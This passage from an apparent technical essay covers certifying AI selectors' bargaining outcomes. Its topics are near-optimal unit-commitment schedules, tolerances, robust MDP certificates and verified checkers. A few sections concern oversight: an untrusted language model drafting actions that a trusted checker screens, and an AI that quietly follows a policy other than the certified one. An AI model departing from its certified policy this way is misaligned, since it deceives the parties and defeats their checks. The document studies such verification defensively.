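This matters in practice in electricity markets, where an operator decides each day which power plants will run in each hour of the next day, aiming for the lowest total cost. Plants have start-up costs and minimum outputs, so this *unit commitment* problem involves many yes-or-no choices, and the operator has only a few hours to solve it. According to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), operators often accept schedules with optimality gaps of 0.1% or 0.001%, and which near-optimal schedule they get is random.

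Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, simulated a competitive electricity market with a scheduling program from the Californian utility PG&E. Schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual plants very different profits. The plants that often set the market price were affected most.

When the American grid operator PJM moved to a more accurate optimisation method, it saved about $90 million a year in production costs, according to slides from FERC (2020), the US energy regulator. But *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) found that better optimisation doesn't reliably stabilise profits. The study used offers from all 276 dispatchable plants in the New England market. The older method produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.53%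 and 1.82% more than the cheapest one. In each, between 109 and 141 plants earned a different surplus than in the cheapest schedule. One plant that lost $18,499 in the cheapest schedule made $152 on average in the other eleven.

They then ran the newer method on the operator's full problem until it reached the optimum, which had a total surplus of $10.9 million. The program found 38 other schedules on the way. These are five of them, with the difference in plants' surplus from the optimal schedule:

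| Schedule | Shortfall in total surplus | Average difference per MWh | Largest difference per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $130,141 | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17th | $13,987 | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 21st | $6,506 | $0.19 | $4.30 |
| 34th | $111 | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38th | $0.09 | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The 34th schedule was over a hundred times closer to the optimum than the 17th, but it shifted plants' surplus about six times as much on average. An operator who tightened the tolerance from 0.2% to 0.002% might have made matters worse for individual plants.

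In a simplified version of the problem, two plants submitted identical offers. The optimal schedule treated them alike, but every near-optimal schedule found before it treated them differently. The choice of schedule also affects plants that run the same hours in every schedule, because it can change which plant sets the price. One schedule within 0.005% of the lowest cost raised the price for one hour from $59.72 to $114.95.

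Operators usually top up the revenue of any plant that doesn't recover the costs stated in its offer. In the eleven older-method schedules, these payments cut the average difference in surplus per plant from $1,261–$1,806 to $845–$1,225. The largest differences, $23,556–$33,641, didn't change because they came from plants that earned more than they would have under the cheapest schedule.

Eldridge and colleagues found a better remedy, which is to change how operators compute prices. They collected 235 schedules within 0.1% of the lowest known cost and, for each one, added up the absolute changes in plants' profits and consumers' surplus. Under the standard pricing rule, these changes averaged 10.1% of the system's cost in a test system with 96 plants and 0.80% in data from PJM with about 1,000 plants. The averages fell to 0.12% and 0.01% under a rule that takes prices from a tight relaxation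 of the scheduling problem, in which plants may be partly switched on.

The tight rule works because its prices don't depend on which schedule the operator picks. Eldridge and colleagues proved that, under such prices, the total redistribution is at most twice the schedule's gap plus four times the difference between the schedule's cost and the relaxed problem's optimum. The reservoir has no prices to adjust, so its parties could copy this remedy only by paying each other compensation.

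### Near-optimal energy systems

Researchers who plan whole energy systems deliberately explore the tolerance because their models leave out things that matter in real decisions. After finding the cheapest system, they look for very different systems that cost only slightly more. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) does this for European electricity. It sets a permitted extra cost of between 0.5% and 10%, then minimises and maximises the capacity of each technology within that limit, producing 1,968 near-optimal systems. Even at 0.5%, investment could vary widely. At 10%, the only things a fully renewable system had to include were some wind power, either onshore or offshore, some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid.

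The freedom is greatest for individual regions. In *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues (2023) studied seven European regions in a net-zero system, allowing 5% extra cost and keeping only designs that worked in all twelve of their scenarios for weather, costs and land use. Europe as a whole needed at least €34 billion a year of hydrogen infrastructure, but any single region could do without it. Germany's renewable investment averaged €44.2 billion a year in the cheapest designs but could fall to €19.7 billion.

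In *Using Modeling All Alternatives to explore 55% decarbonization scenarios*, Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2023) drew 30,000 ways of dividing emission targets among European countries, all within 18% of the lowest cost. Every country's power sector had zero emissions in at least one of them, including Poland's, which is among the hardest to clean up. But very few cost less than 5% extra, so a 5% tolerance would have excluded most of them. Most of the tolerances in these studies are far looser than a solver needs. The studies measure how much room for political choice remains when only the total cost is limited, and a selector would have the same room if the parties agreed only on a total and a tolerance.

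### Limiting the selector's choice

The parties can state the tolerance for each party instead of for the total. For example, they can require each party's gain to be within 1% of its gain under the Nash rule. With two parties, the checker can enforce this by requiring a Nash product within 0.01% of the proved bound. A linear program can meet that requirement easily, since its rounding errors are usually far smaller. Meeting it by simulation is much harder. It took 32,000 runs to estimate a neural policy's weighted total to within 0.5 out of 48, or about 1%, and a precision of 0.01% would take 320 million, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Setting a tolerance for each party also doesn't help when the rule itself has a tie, because there is then no single payoff for a party to stay close to.

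A second agreed criterion settles ties. If the parties maximise the smallest payoff among the policies that score 20 under weights of 1 and 2, each gets 20/3. The selector certifies this in two stages, as with lexicographic maximin. With a tolerance, though, optimising the second criterion gives up as much of the first as the tolerance allows, as long as this improves the second. If the parties accept a total payoff within 1% of 14 and then maximise the smallest payoff, the outcome is (7.72, 6.14). At a 5% tolerance it is 20/3 each, so the second criterion has effectively replaced the first. The parties also have to agree on the second criterion in advance. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) scores near-optimal electricity systems for distributional justice to study how the results change with the definition of justice.

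A fixed tie-break is easier to check but can be unfair if the same situation recurs. Eldridge and colleagues give an example with five identical plants, of which only four need to run. At a price of $25, each plant that runs earns $250 and the idle one earns nothing. A rule such as "leave out the plant with the highest number" would cost the same owner $250 every day, so the parties would need to rotate the order. When schedules only nearly tie, it is also hard to prove that the chosen one is the first on the list that passes, because the selector must show that every earlier schedule fails.

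Schrock (2022), in *Optimization Methods for Day Ahead Unit Commitment*, suggests that it might be common to break ties by adding a small random amount to each plant's cost. Whoever draws those amounts decides which plants run. Davidad's early plan for a bargaining solver avoided this kind of problem with publicly verifiable randomness, a draw that anyone can confirm and nobody can manipulate. With a fair public draw, each of the five plants would expect to earn $200 a day.

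The selector has to fix the list of candidates before the draw, or they could rerun the solver until the list suited the draw. The list also needs a rule about near-duplicates, because they change the odds. In the tie under weights of 1 and 2, a fair draw between the two plans is worth (4, 8) on average, but if the selector listed the release to Farms three times in slightly different versions, the average would be (2, 9). A fair draw also doesn't reduce the stakes for a party that faces it only once.

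The selector could also publish the range of outcomes that pass. In a finite MDP with lotteries and a tolerance on a weighted total, this takes two linear programs for each party, one for its lowest payoff and one for its highest. With a weight of 1 for Town, 2 for Farms and no tolerance, Town's range is 0 to 8 and Farms' is 6 to 10. These ranges don't show which combinations of payoffs are possible. For example, Town can't get 8 while Farms gets 10.

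*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) also maps the combinations, for any convex model. Its method keeps an inner shape, made of mixtures of the near-optimal solutions found so far, and an outer shape that must contain every near-optimal solution. Each step takes the point of the outer shape farthest from the inner one and finds the near-optimal solution closest to that point. This solution enlarges the inner shape, and its multipliers cut a piece off the outer one. The largest distance from the outer shape to the inner one is a proved limit on how far any missed solution can be from the inner shape. On a model of the Swiss energy system, the usual heuristics missed large parts of the near-optimal region.

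In the original method, finding the farthest point was taking more than eight hours by the 94th step of one test. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, proved that the point is always a corner of the outer shape, and their version took at most seven seconds at each of 247 steps. That test mapped eight technologies. Mapping the payoffs of two or three parties should be much easier. Publishing the range still doesn't stop the selector from picking an extreme outcome, but it lets the parties see that the outcome is extreme.

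### Spending a tolerance over time

A tolerance can also be an allowance that an AI system uses up as it acts. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets an untrusted model draft several actions at a time, so that a slow, trusted solver doesn't have to compute each one. A checker simulates the draft and cuts it off at the first action that breaks a hard constraint. A value function then estimates the remaining cost. The system accepts the longest part of the draft for which the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost exceeds the original estimate by no more than a fraction τ. If no part qualifies, the solver chooses the next action.

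Because each accepted part starts where the last one ended, the estimates in between cancel in the sum. The total cost therefore exceeds the solver's by at most the sum of the allowances, plus a term for errors in the value function at each accepted part and any excess from the solver's own repairs.

In a battery-control test, a 12-billion-parameter language model broke constraints in 98% of runs when it acted directly and in none when it only drafted. In a 48-step unit commitment test, drafts from an 8-billion-parameter model made the system 2.96 times as fast on average and raised the cost by 2.1%. The tolerance for each accepted part was 15% of the remaining cost. If a run had twelve equal parts and the remaining cost fell evenly, these allowances would add up to almost the run's entire cost, so the guarantee on total cost can be much weaker than the measured 2.1% increase.

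The guarantee also covers only the system's total cost, which it compares with the solver's rather than with the true optimum. An extra cost of 2.1% exceeds that of any of the eleven New England schedules, so a market run this way would probably also shift profits among its plants.

A budget on a weighted total can miss a large loss to one party. In the reservoir example, suppose the agreed policy is to share and repair, and the AI keeps a budget on the weighted total with weights of 1 and 2. A draft that releases everything to Farms on day one scores 20, the same as the agreed policy, so the AI accepts it without using any of its budget, even though Town's payoff drops from 8 to 0. If each party had its own value function and budget, the AI would reject the draft because Town would lose everything it was due.

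## What if the world model behind the proof is wrong?

If the world model is wrong only about the options the AI rejected, a proof that the chosen policy meets the floors still holds. A proof that the policy is efficient may fail, because it compares the policy with those options, which people may never have tried.

Suppose the reservoir's model contains one mistake. Some of the water the AI releases to Farms seeps into Town's wells, so this release is really worth (4, 10) instead of (0, 10). Sharing and repairing is still worth (8, 6), so it still meets both floors. It is also still efficient, because with equal weights it scores 14 and no other plan scores more. But it is no longer the Nash outcome. A lottery that releases to Farms one time in four, and otherwise shares and repairs, is worth (7, 7), which has a product of 49, compared with 48 for sharing and repairing. The selector's certificate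 was valid in the wrong model, and following it gives Farms 6 instead of 7.

### Reading error margins from slack

The slack in a certificate shows how wrong the model can be before the certificate fails. With Nash weights of 3 for Town and 4 for Farms, the release to Farms scores 40 against a state value of 48, which leaves a slack of 8. The inequality therefore still holds if the model understates Town's payoff from that release by up to 8/3, or Farms' payoff by up to 2. For the Nash rule these margins are exact, because the ratio test fails only when the policy is no longer the Nash outcome.

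If the claim is only that the policy is efficient, the selector can choose weights that put the slack where the model is least reliable. Equal weights tolerate an error of 4 in what Town gets from the release to Farms. Weights of 3 and 2 tolerate an error of 16/3, the most possible, but leave no slack for the release to Town.

Overstating the value of a rejected option does not invalidate the proof. A cautious modeller can therefore use high estimates for the rejected options and low estimates for the selected policy. If the certificate passes with those estimates, it also holds in reality. But high estimates use up slack, so an efficient policy may fail.

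Transition probabilities can be wrong too. Suppose the reservoir leaks, and sharing leaves enough water for day two only with probability *q*, which the model took to be 1. Sharing and repairing is then worth 2 + 6*q* to Town and 2 + 4*q* to Farms. The more ambitious the claim, the less leakage it survives:

| Claim about sharing and repairing | Smallest *q* for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Town gets at least 4 | 0.33 |
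| Farms gets at least 4 | 0.50 |
| The policy is efficient | about 0.70 |
| The policy is the Nash outcome | 0.75 |

At *q* = 0.6 the payoffs are (5.6, 4.4). Both floors hold, but a coin toss between the two releases would be better for both parties, with expected payoffs of (6, 5).

Someone still has to find out what *q* is. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for inferring such probabilities from an agent's behaviour. The method offers the agent pairs of goals that require different numbers of successes in *n* attempts at one transition, and finds the point where its choice switches. If the agent's success rate on these goals is within a fraction δ of the best possible, the estimate of a probability *p* is off by at most 1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2δ). With nine attempts and δ = 0.05, that is less than 0.07, which is precise enough for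 the leak. However, the algorithm decides whether to certify a transition by comparing its estimate with a reference value, which somebody has to supply.

Lu and colleagues argue that an agent can succeed even if its world model is wrong about transitions it never relies on, so it is enough to certify the ones it needs. This holds for proving the floors, but to prove efficiency the parties also need to know what the two releases would do.

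### Three meanings of efficiency in a set of models

Instead of one model, the modellers can state a set, such as every *q* from 0.8 to 1. Floors extend to a set easily, since the policy only has to meet them in every model. "Efficient" could mean at least three things:

- The policy is efficient in worst-case payoffs. Each party's payoff is the lowest it could get in any of the models, and no other policy dominates these numbers.
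- The policy is efficient in every model, so that no policy dominates it in any one of them.
- Nobody can improve the policy across the whole set. No other policy is at least as good for every party in every model and better for some party in some model.

The third idea comes from Iancu and Trichakis (2014). *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* studies a single objective and defines a solution as *Pareto robustly optimal* if it has the best worst case and also passes this test.

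Comparing only worst-case payoffs can hide waste. Suppose the AI can repair the channel with clay or with concrete. In a dry year either repair is worth (6, 4) to the two parties. In a wet year clay is still worth (6, 4), but concrete is worth (8, 5). Clay is efficient in worst-case payoffs because the two repairs have the same worst case, yet concrete is never worse and sometimes better for both parties. *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* (Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a logistics company that can build five hubs. Any five earn 25 in the worst case, but a choice that includes one particular pair earns up to 30 in other cases. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) finds the same problem in two-stage decisions, where most solution methods consider only the worst case.

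Requiring efficiency in every model can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose there are also two specialised repairs. One is worth (9, 6) in a wet year and (1, 1) in a dry year, and the other is worth (1, 1) in a wet year and (9, 6) in a dry year. If the AI has to choose before it knows the weather, the ordinary repair is a good hedge. But it is efficient in neither model, because one of the specialised repairs beats it in a wet year and the other beats it in a dry year. Releasing everything to Town is efficient in both, because no other option gives Town 12.

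The hedge satisfies the third definition. To prove this, the selector can treat each party in each kind of year as a separate party and give all four a weight of 1. Sharing and then making the ordinary repair scores 28, and no other plan scores more than 25. The three-line proof of efficiency then applies unchanged. A policy that is efficient in every model also satisfies the third definition, since an improvement across the set would be an improvement in at least one model.

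Taking each party's worst case separately causes a further problem when one source of error affects several parties. Suppose one plan is worth (4, 10) in a wet year and (10, 4) in a dry year, and another is worth (5, 5) in both. The worst-case payoffs are (4, 4) and (5, 5), so the first definition rejects the first plan. But (4, 4) can never occur, because it combines Town's payoff in a wet year with Farms' payoff in a dry year. Bokrantz and Fredriksson object to separate worst cases for this reason in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013). They study proton therapy for cancer and argue that planning against impossible combinations of errors makes treatment worse under the errors that can occur.

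The leak doesn't have this problem. A lower *q* is never better for either party, so the model with *q* = 0.8 is the worst for both, and an ordinary certificate in that model proves efficiency in worst-case payoffs. Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021), in *The price of multiobjective robustness*, note that this simplification doesn't always work when one uncertain quantity affects several objectives. They also study *light robustness*, a compromise similar to a tolerance, in which the parties first state how much they would give up in the most likely model and then look for the best worst-case payoffs within that limit.

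### Certificates for a set of models

The Bellman inequality has a robust counterpart. Suppose that, after the policy is fixed, an adversary picks the least favourable model in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the equation for the best worst-case value, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and *r* is the weighted reward:

V(s) = max over π, min over p, of Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

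A certificate based on this equation has two parts. The first is a lower bound on the selected policy's payoff, which the checker gets by testing the reversed Bellman inequality in every model of the set, or only at the corners if the set is a polytope. The second is an upper bound on the worst-case payoff of all other policies. For this, the selector publishes one unfavourable model from the set and an ordinary value function for it. The value function limits what any policy can earn in that model, and no policy's worst case can be better than that limit.

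For the leak, with *q* between 0.8 and 1 and weights of 3 and 4, both halves give 14 + 0.8 × 34 = 41.2. The releases score 40 and 36 both in the worst model and at *q* = 1, where sharing and repairing scores 48, so these weights also prove that sharing and repairing is efficient in every model in the set.

The two halves are guaranteed to meet if the set of models is closed, convex and *rectangular*. Rectangular means that the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of the other states. Even then, the best policy may need to randomise with irrational probabilities, so the parties again need a tolerance.

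Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. Suppose Farms' soil is either sandy, which leaks but makes a firm base for repairs, or clay, which holds water but gives way under repairs. Checking each state separately protects against soil that both leaks and gives way, though neither type does both. The lower bound is still valid, but it may be too low to match the upper bound. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) cites the result that finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones.

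Policies can also tie for the best worst-case weighted total, as clay and concrete did. In an example by Abate and colleagues, an agent tries to move to a state where it earns rewards, and one action is always twice as likely to succeed as the other. In the worst model neither ever succeeds, so every policy has the same worst-case return of 0. Only the policy that always takes the better action is undominated. Abate and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that is both undominated and optimal in the worst case, and they give an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than the usual method. Their results cover one objective and rectangular sets of models.

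Adelhütte and colleagues prove that a single optimisation can test for such waste if the payoff changes linearly with the uncertain quantity and the set is convex. The optimisation maximises the payoff at any one model in the interior of the set, among solutions that do no worse than the tested one in any model. If the tested solution already achieves this maximum, it is Pareto robustly optimal. One interior model is enough because it is a mixture that gives some weight to every corner, so a gain at any corner raises its payoff, and the constraint rules out losses elsewhere that could cancel the gain. With two parties, the selector could maximise the sum of their gains instead. The leak enters the payoffs linearly because it matters on only one night. Over many nights the probabilities multiply, so the theorem no longer applies directly.

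The order of the steps matters when weights and worst cases are combined. Bokrantz and Fredriksson describe two plans whose costs to two parties depend on which of three models is true. Plan A costs (1, 4), (1, 1) or (4, 1), and plan B costs (0, 2), (2, 2) or (2, 0). B doesn't dominate A, because A is cheaper for both parties in the second model. But if each party's weight is fixed before taking the worst model, B has the lower worst-case weighted cost whatever the weights. This is because B's worst case is (2, 2), while the average of A's (1, 4) and (4, 1) is (2.5, 2.5). Separate weights for each party in each model avoid this, since A has the lower total weighted cost when the second model gets enough weight.

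Those separate weights make the upper bound harder to compute when the transition probabilities differ, because a policy can learn which model is true as it goes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. In the first model, button one gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and button two does nothing. In the second model, button two gives a reward of 4 and ends the run, and button one does nothing. Each step of delay halves the reward. Pressing button one and then button two is worth 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. A policy without memory that is worth 2 in the second model is worth only 0.8 in the first.

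Solving each model separately gives a valid upper bound on the sum of the two payoffs, 1 + 4 = 5. But this bound assumes the agent knows the model in advance. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is 4.5, by pressing two and then one. Computing the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, even for two models with equal weights.

### When the parties believe different models

So far the parties have agreed on the probabilities. Suppose instead that they disagree about whether an upstream gauge will read high or low before the AI acts. The reading doesn't change the payoff of any action. Town is 90% sure it will be high, and Farms is 90% sure it will be low. If a policy releases the water to Town when the reading is high and to Farms when it is low, Town expects 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and Farms expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, each by its own beliefs. Both prefer this to the (8, 6) from sharing and repairing.

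Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that policies of this kind are unavoidable if efficiency means efficiency by each party's own beliefs. A policy is then efficient if and only if, for some starting weights, it always maximises a weighted total in which:

- each party's expected payoff comes from that party's own model, and
- each party's current weight is its starting weight times the probability that its model gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's actions.

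Weight therefore shifts towards whichever party predicted events better. Critch uses the weak definition of efficiency, so some starting weights may be zero.

The proof combines the two models into one problem, in which a coin toss hidden from the AI decides at the start whether the AI is in Town's world with Town's utility or in Farms' world with Farms' utility. The starting weights set the odds. A policy is efficient exactly when it is optimal in this combined problem. When the AI updates on the gauge reading, the odds on the coin change, and the new odds are the shifted weights.

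This also gives a certificate. With starting weights of 1 and 1, a high reading leaves Town with a weight of 0.9 and Farms with 0.1:

| Reading | Release to Town | Release to Farms | Share, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10.8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Low | 1.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |

The largest numbers in the two rows add up to 19.8, so when each party's payoff is calculated from its own beliefs, no policy's payoffs can have a larger sum. The bet on the gauge reaches this maximum. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob bet a cake on the colour that a robot's sensor will report. Each expects 27 from the bet and 20 from splitting the cake, and no policy with fixed weights gives both of them as much as the bet.

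When both parties have the same model, the weights never shift, and a checker can require one weight per party for the whole run, as before. If their models differ, the checker has to fix the starting weights and compute every shift from beliefs the parties declared in advance. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the result further and examines how an agent with shifting weights behaves in a simple environment.

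The shifts can become extreme. If Farms' model gives each of ten successive readings twice the probability that Town's does, Town's relative weight falls to 1/1,024 of what it was. Floors don't prevent this unless the agreement specifies whose beliefs they refer to. By Town's beliefs, the bet on the gauge is worth 10.8 to Town, above its floor of 4, but if Farms is right about the gauge, the bet is worth only 1.2.

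Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. The paper leaves open how they should trade information and how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs.

### Spurious unanimity

Both parties want the bet on the gauge, but they can't both be right. If the true probability of a high reading is *p*, the bet is worth 12*p* to Town and 10(1 − *p*) to Farms. Compared with (8, 6), Town does at least as well from the bet only if *p* is at least 2/3, and Farms only if *p* is at most 0.4. At *p* = 0.5 the bet is worth (6, 5), which is worse for both.

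The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, in which people favour the same option for reasons that contradict each other. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates it with two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. The paper proposes that society should have to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Under its conditions, society maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, using a weighted average of their beliefs. For the reservoir, this means using one shared model and fixed weights.

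*No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a milder restriction. One option counts as an improvement on another only if everyone involved prefers it under their own beliefs and they would also all prefer it under some single belief. The bet on the gauge fails this test because no value of *p* makes both parties better off. A contract in which a cautious party pays a bolder one to carry a risk can pass, since both may gain even if they agree on the odds.

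There are good replies to both proposals. An average of beliefs needs weights, which gives the parties one more thing to bargain over. The no-betting test only requires that a suitable belief exists, so it can approve an option because of a belief that nobody holds. Critch argues for letting the parties bet because otherwise a party that sees a better deal by its own beliefs may refuse the joint system and build its own. The parties in Critch's model also know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither is simply missing information the other could have shared. But this doesn't help a party that turns out to be wrong, and at least one of them must be wrong about the gauge.

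The choice between these views changes what the checker accepts. With a shared model, weights of 1 and 1 certify sharing and repairing, and the bet on the gauge fails the check for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. With each party's own beliefs, the same starting weights certify the bet, and sharing and repairing fails the check. Both certificates are valid, so the agreement has to specify, before the selector starts, whose beliefs count.

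## Can the parties check the certificate themselves?

The parties can check the certificate themselves in the reservoir example. Suppose the selector announces that sharing and repairing is the Nash outcome and publishes two numbers, 34 for day two and 48 for day one. Farms' bookkeeper can derive the weights of 3 and 4 from the payoffs, test the five Bellman inequalities, and confirm that 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48. This takes a few minutes by hand and doesn't require knowing how the selector found the policy.

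The bookkeeper can't check the certificate by hand for a model with a million states and needs a program to do it. The bookkeeper then has to trust the program, the file it reads, and whoever wrote them.

### Certifying algorithms

Most programs return only an answer, so a user can't tell a right answer from the result of a bug. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that for complex tasks only a *certifying algorithm* is good enough. Such a program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* with a witness *w*. A separate checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is the right answer for *x*.

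Their first example is testing whether the points of a network can be split into two groups so that every link joins points from different groups. A certifying program that answers "yes" also returns the two groups. If it answers "no", it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links. Points around the loop would have to alternate between the groups, which is impossible with an odd number of links. Checking either witness takes one pass through the network.

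The user has to understand why an odd loop rules out a split, but doesn't have to know that every network without a split contains an odd loop. In the reservoir example, the parties likewise need to follow the argument that no policy's expected score can exceed the first number. Only the selector needs linear programming duality, which guarantees that suitable numbers exist.

Checking is easier than solving because it requires no search. For an MDP, the checker computes one sum for each state and action and compares it with a published number. A program that short can realistically be formally proved correct, even when the solver is far too long for such a proof. The checker catches mistakes in the solver's method as well as its code, and it tests every run, including those on inputs for which nobody knows the answer.

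The authors' interest in certificates came partly from a bug in LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher developed. The bug was in a program that tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing links. According to Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah, in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, it surfaced only after years of intensive use.

### A verified checker for MDPs

Programs that analyse MDPs have the same problem. Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error: bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in outside components such as commercial linear programming solvers. Their certificates cover all four because the checker tests only the result.

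The certificates rely on *fixed points*, which are lists of state values that one step of the Bellman calculation leaves unchanged. The true values are a fixed point, but there may be others. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski implies that if one step raises none of the published values, they are at least as large as those in the smallest fixed point. When the values are probabilities of reaching a target, the smallest fixed point gives the true values.

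In the paper's example, a system has two actions in its starting state. One leads back to the start, to the target or to a dead end, each with probability 1/3. The other always leads to the target. The claim is that the smallest possible probability of reaching the target is at most 1/2, and the certificate assigns 1/2 to the start, 1 to the target and 0 to the dead end. The checker computes 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2 for the first action and 1 for the second. The smaller result doesn't exceed the 1/2 assigned to the start, so the claim holds. A certificate that assigned 0.4 to the start would fail, because the smaller result would be about 0.47.

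Chatterjee and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that any certificate passing the tests is correct. Isabelle then generated a working checker from the verified definitions. The checker calculates with exact fractions.

They ran the method on 447 test problems, with four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each attempt. At least one of their two best methods solved and certified 396 of them. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually timed out for models with more than ten million. The verified checker finished within a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds for those with up to about a million. Running it roughly doubled the total time and pushed some problems over their limits. Much of the checker's time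 was spent reading the files.

The certificates also exposed bugs in the authors' own additions to Storm while they were writing them.

This checker handles one reward at a time, which is enough for the main step of an efficiency proof because the weighted total is a single reward. The bound of 48 is therefore an upper bound on a maximal expected reward, a kind of claim the checker covers. The format attaches rewards to states, so the reservoir would need an extra state for each action. Someone would still have to write and verify the code that turns the parties' gains into weights and adds up their weighted rewards.

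### Rounding

An exact checker rejects a certificate if rounding has pushed its value even slightly below the true one, such as 33.9999999 instead of 34. In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, the ordinary floating-point method produced many such certificates. Their first repair, rounding every step in the safe direction, can slow the solver down or stop it from converging. Their second, smoothing, mixes each newly calculated value with the old one, which also slows the solver down. Using exact fractions throughout makes every certificate valid, but the fractions can become very long.

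The best floating-point variant combined safe rounding with smoothing that kept 5% of the old value at each step. This variant and the exact method each solved many problems that the other couldn't. Adding certificates typically no more than doubled the exact method's running time and multiplied the floating-point variant's by 1.5 to 4.

The upper and lower bounds in these tests could differ by up to one part in a million. That is precise enough for most purposes, but the square-root law applies here too, so with a gap that large the true payoffs of a two-party Nash outcome could still differ from the published ones by about 0.14%.

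### What a valid certificate takes for granted

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a checked certificate to mean what it appears to mean. A party can inspect some of it alone:

| Part of the trusted base | Example of an error that a valid proof would miss | What a party can inspect alone |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The reservoir leaks | Whether the model includes the options it cares about |
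| Utility functions | Farms exaggerates what water is worth to it | Its own |
| Disagreement point | Town overstates the value of its tankers | Its own fallback, and that of any default policy inside the model |
| Match between certified and deployed policy | The AI follows a different rule from the one in the file | Very little, without access to the machine |
| Checker | The program skips an inequality | All of it, if the program is short |

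The world model is the hardest item to check, because it may take more data and expertise than any single party has. Farms can see from the file that the model assumes no leak, but would need measurements to know whether there is one. The parties can hire one hydrologist together and share the cost.

The model also exists in two forms, a short description that people write and a long list of states and transitions that software generates from it for the checker to read. Chatterjee and colleagues verified neither this expansion nor the code that reads and writes the files. If the software dropped the repair action during expansion, a valid certificate would present the coin toss between the two releases, worth (6, 5), as the Nash outcome. A party can check for this error by expanding the description with an independent tool and comparing the two lists.

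Observing the AI's actions is a poor way to test whether it follows the certified policy, especially if that policy uses lotteries. Under the egalitarian rule, the AI should release the water to Farms one time in six. If it did so one time in four, Town's payoff would drop from 6.67 to 6, but Town would need records of about 170 dry years to have a good chance of noticing. Publicly verifiable randomness solves this problem because everyone can work out which action the draw requires, so a single wrong action shows that the AI has departed from the policy.

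A party that doesn't trust the checker can write its own. The certificate is only a list of numbers, so Town and Farms can each test it with a different program, in a different language, on different machines. Even a formally verified checker depends on the processor, the operating system and the compiler, which McConnell and colleagues note a complete verification would also have to cover.

### Outsiders checking a stock exchange

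Researchers have used a verified program to check an allocation that someone else computed. Many stock exchanges open the day with a call auction, in which they collect buy and sell orders and match them at one price. Regulators require the matching to be fair, meaning an order can't trade unless every more competitive order on its side has traded in full. The matching must also have the largest volume that a single price allows.

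*Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh, 2021) presents a matching program, proved correct in the proof assistant Coq, so that exchanges and regulators could compare its output with an exchange's own. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) extends this work, which now contains about 450 lemmas and theorems.

The comparison depends on a uniqueness theorem. The rules leave open who trades with whom, so several matchings can satisfy them, but all of these give each order the same traded quantity. If an exchange's quantities differ from those of the verified program, the exchange has broken a rule or kept faulty records. The Nash rule has the same useful property, because all the policies it allows give the same payoffs.

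Garg and colleagues obtained one day's data from a prominent exchange and checked the 100 largest stocks. The program reported a violation for three. In each case, the exchange had left out a seller who would accept any price, although it had matched buyers who would pay any price. They then found an update to each of these orders that had the same price as the auction and the same time, to the microsecond. They suspected that the exchange's own system had created the updates. When they removed the three orders from the data, the violations disappeared.

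The check worked, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the exchange had done anything wrong, because it might have been applying a rule they didn't know. They wrote that they hoped the exchange was aware of the matter. Readers can't follow it up because the researchers masked the names of the exchange and the stocks for privacy.

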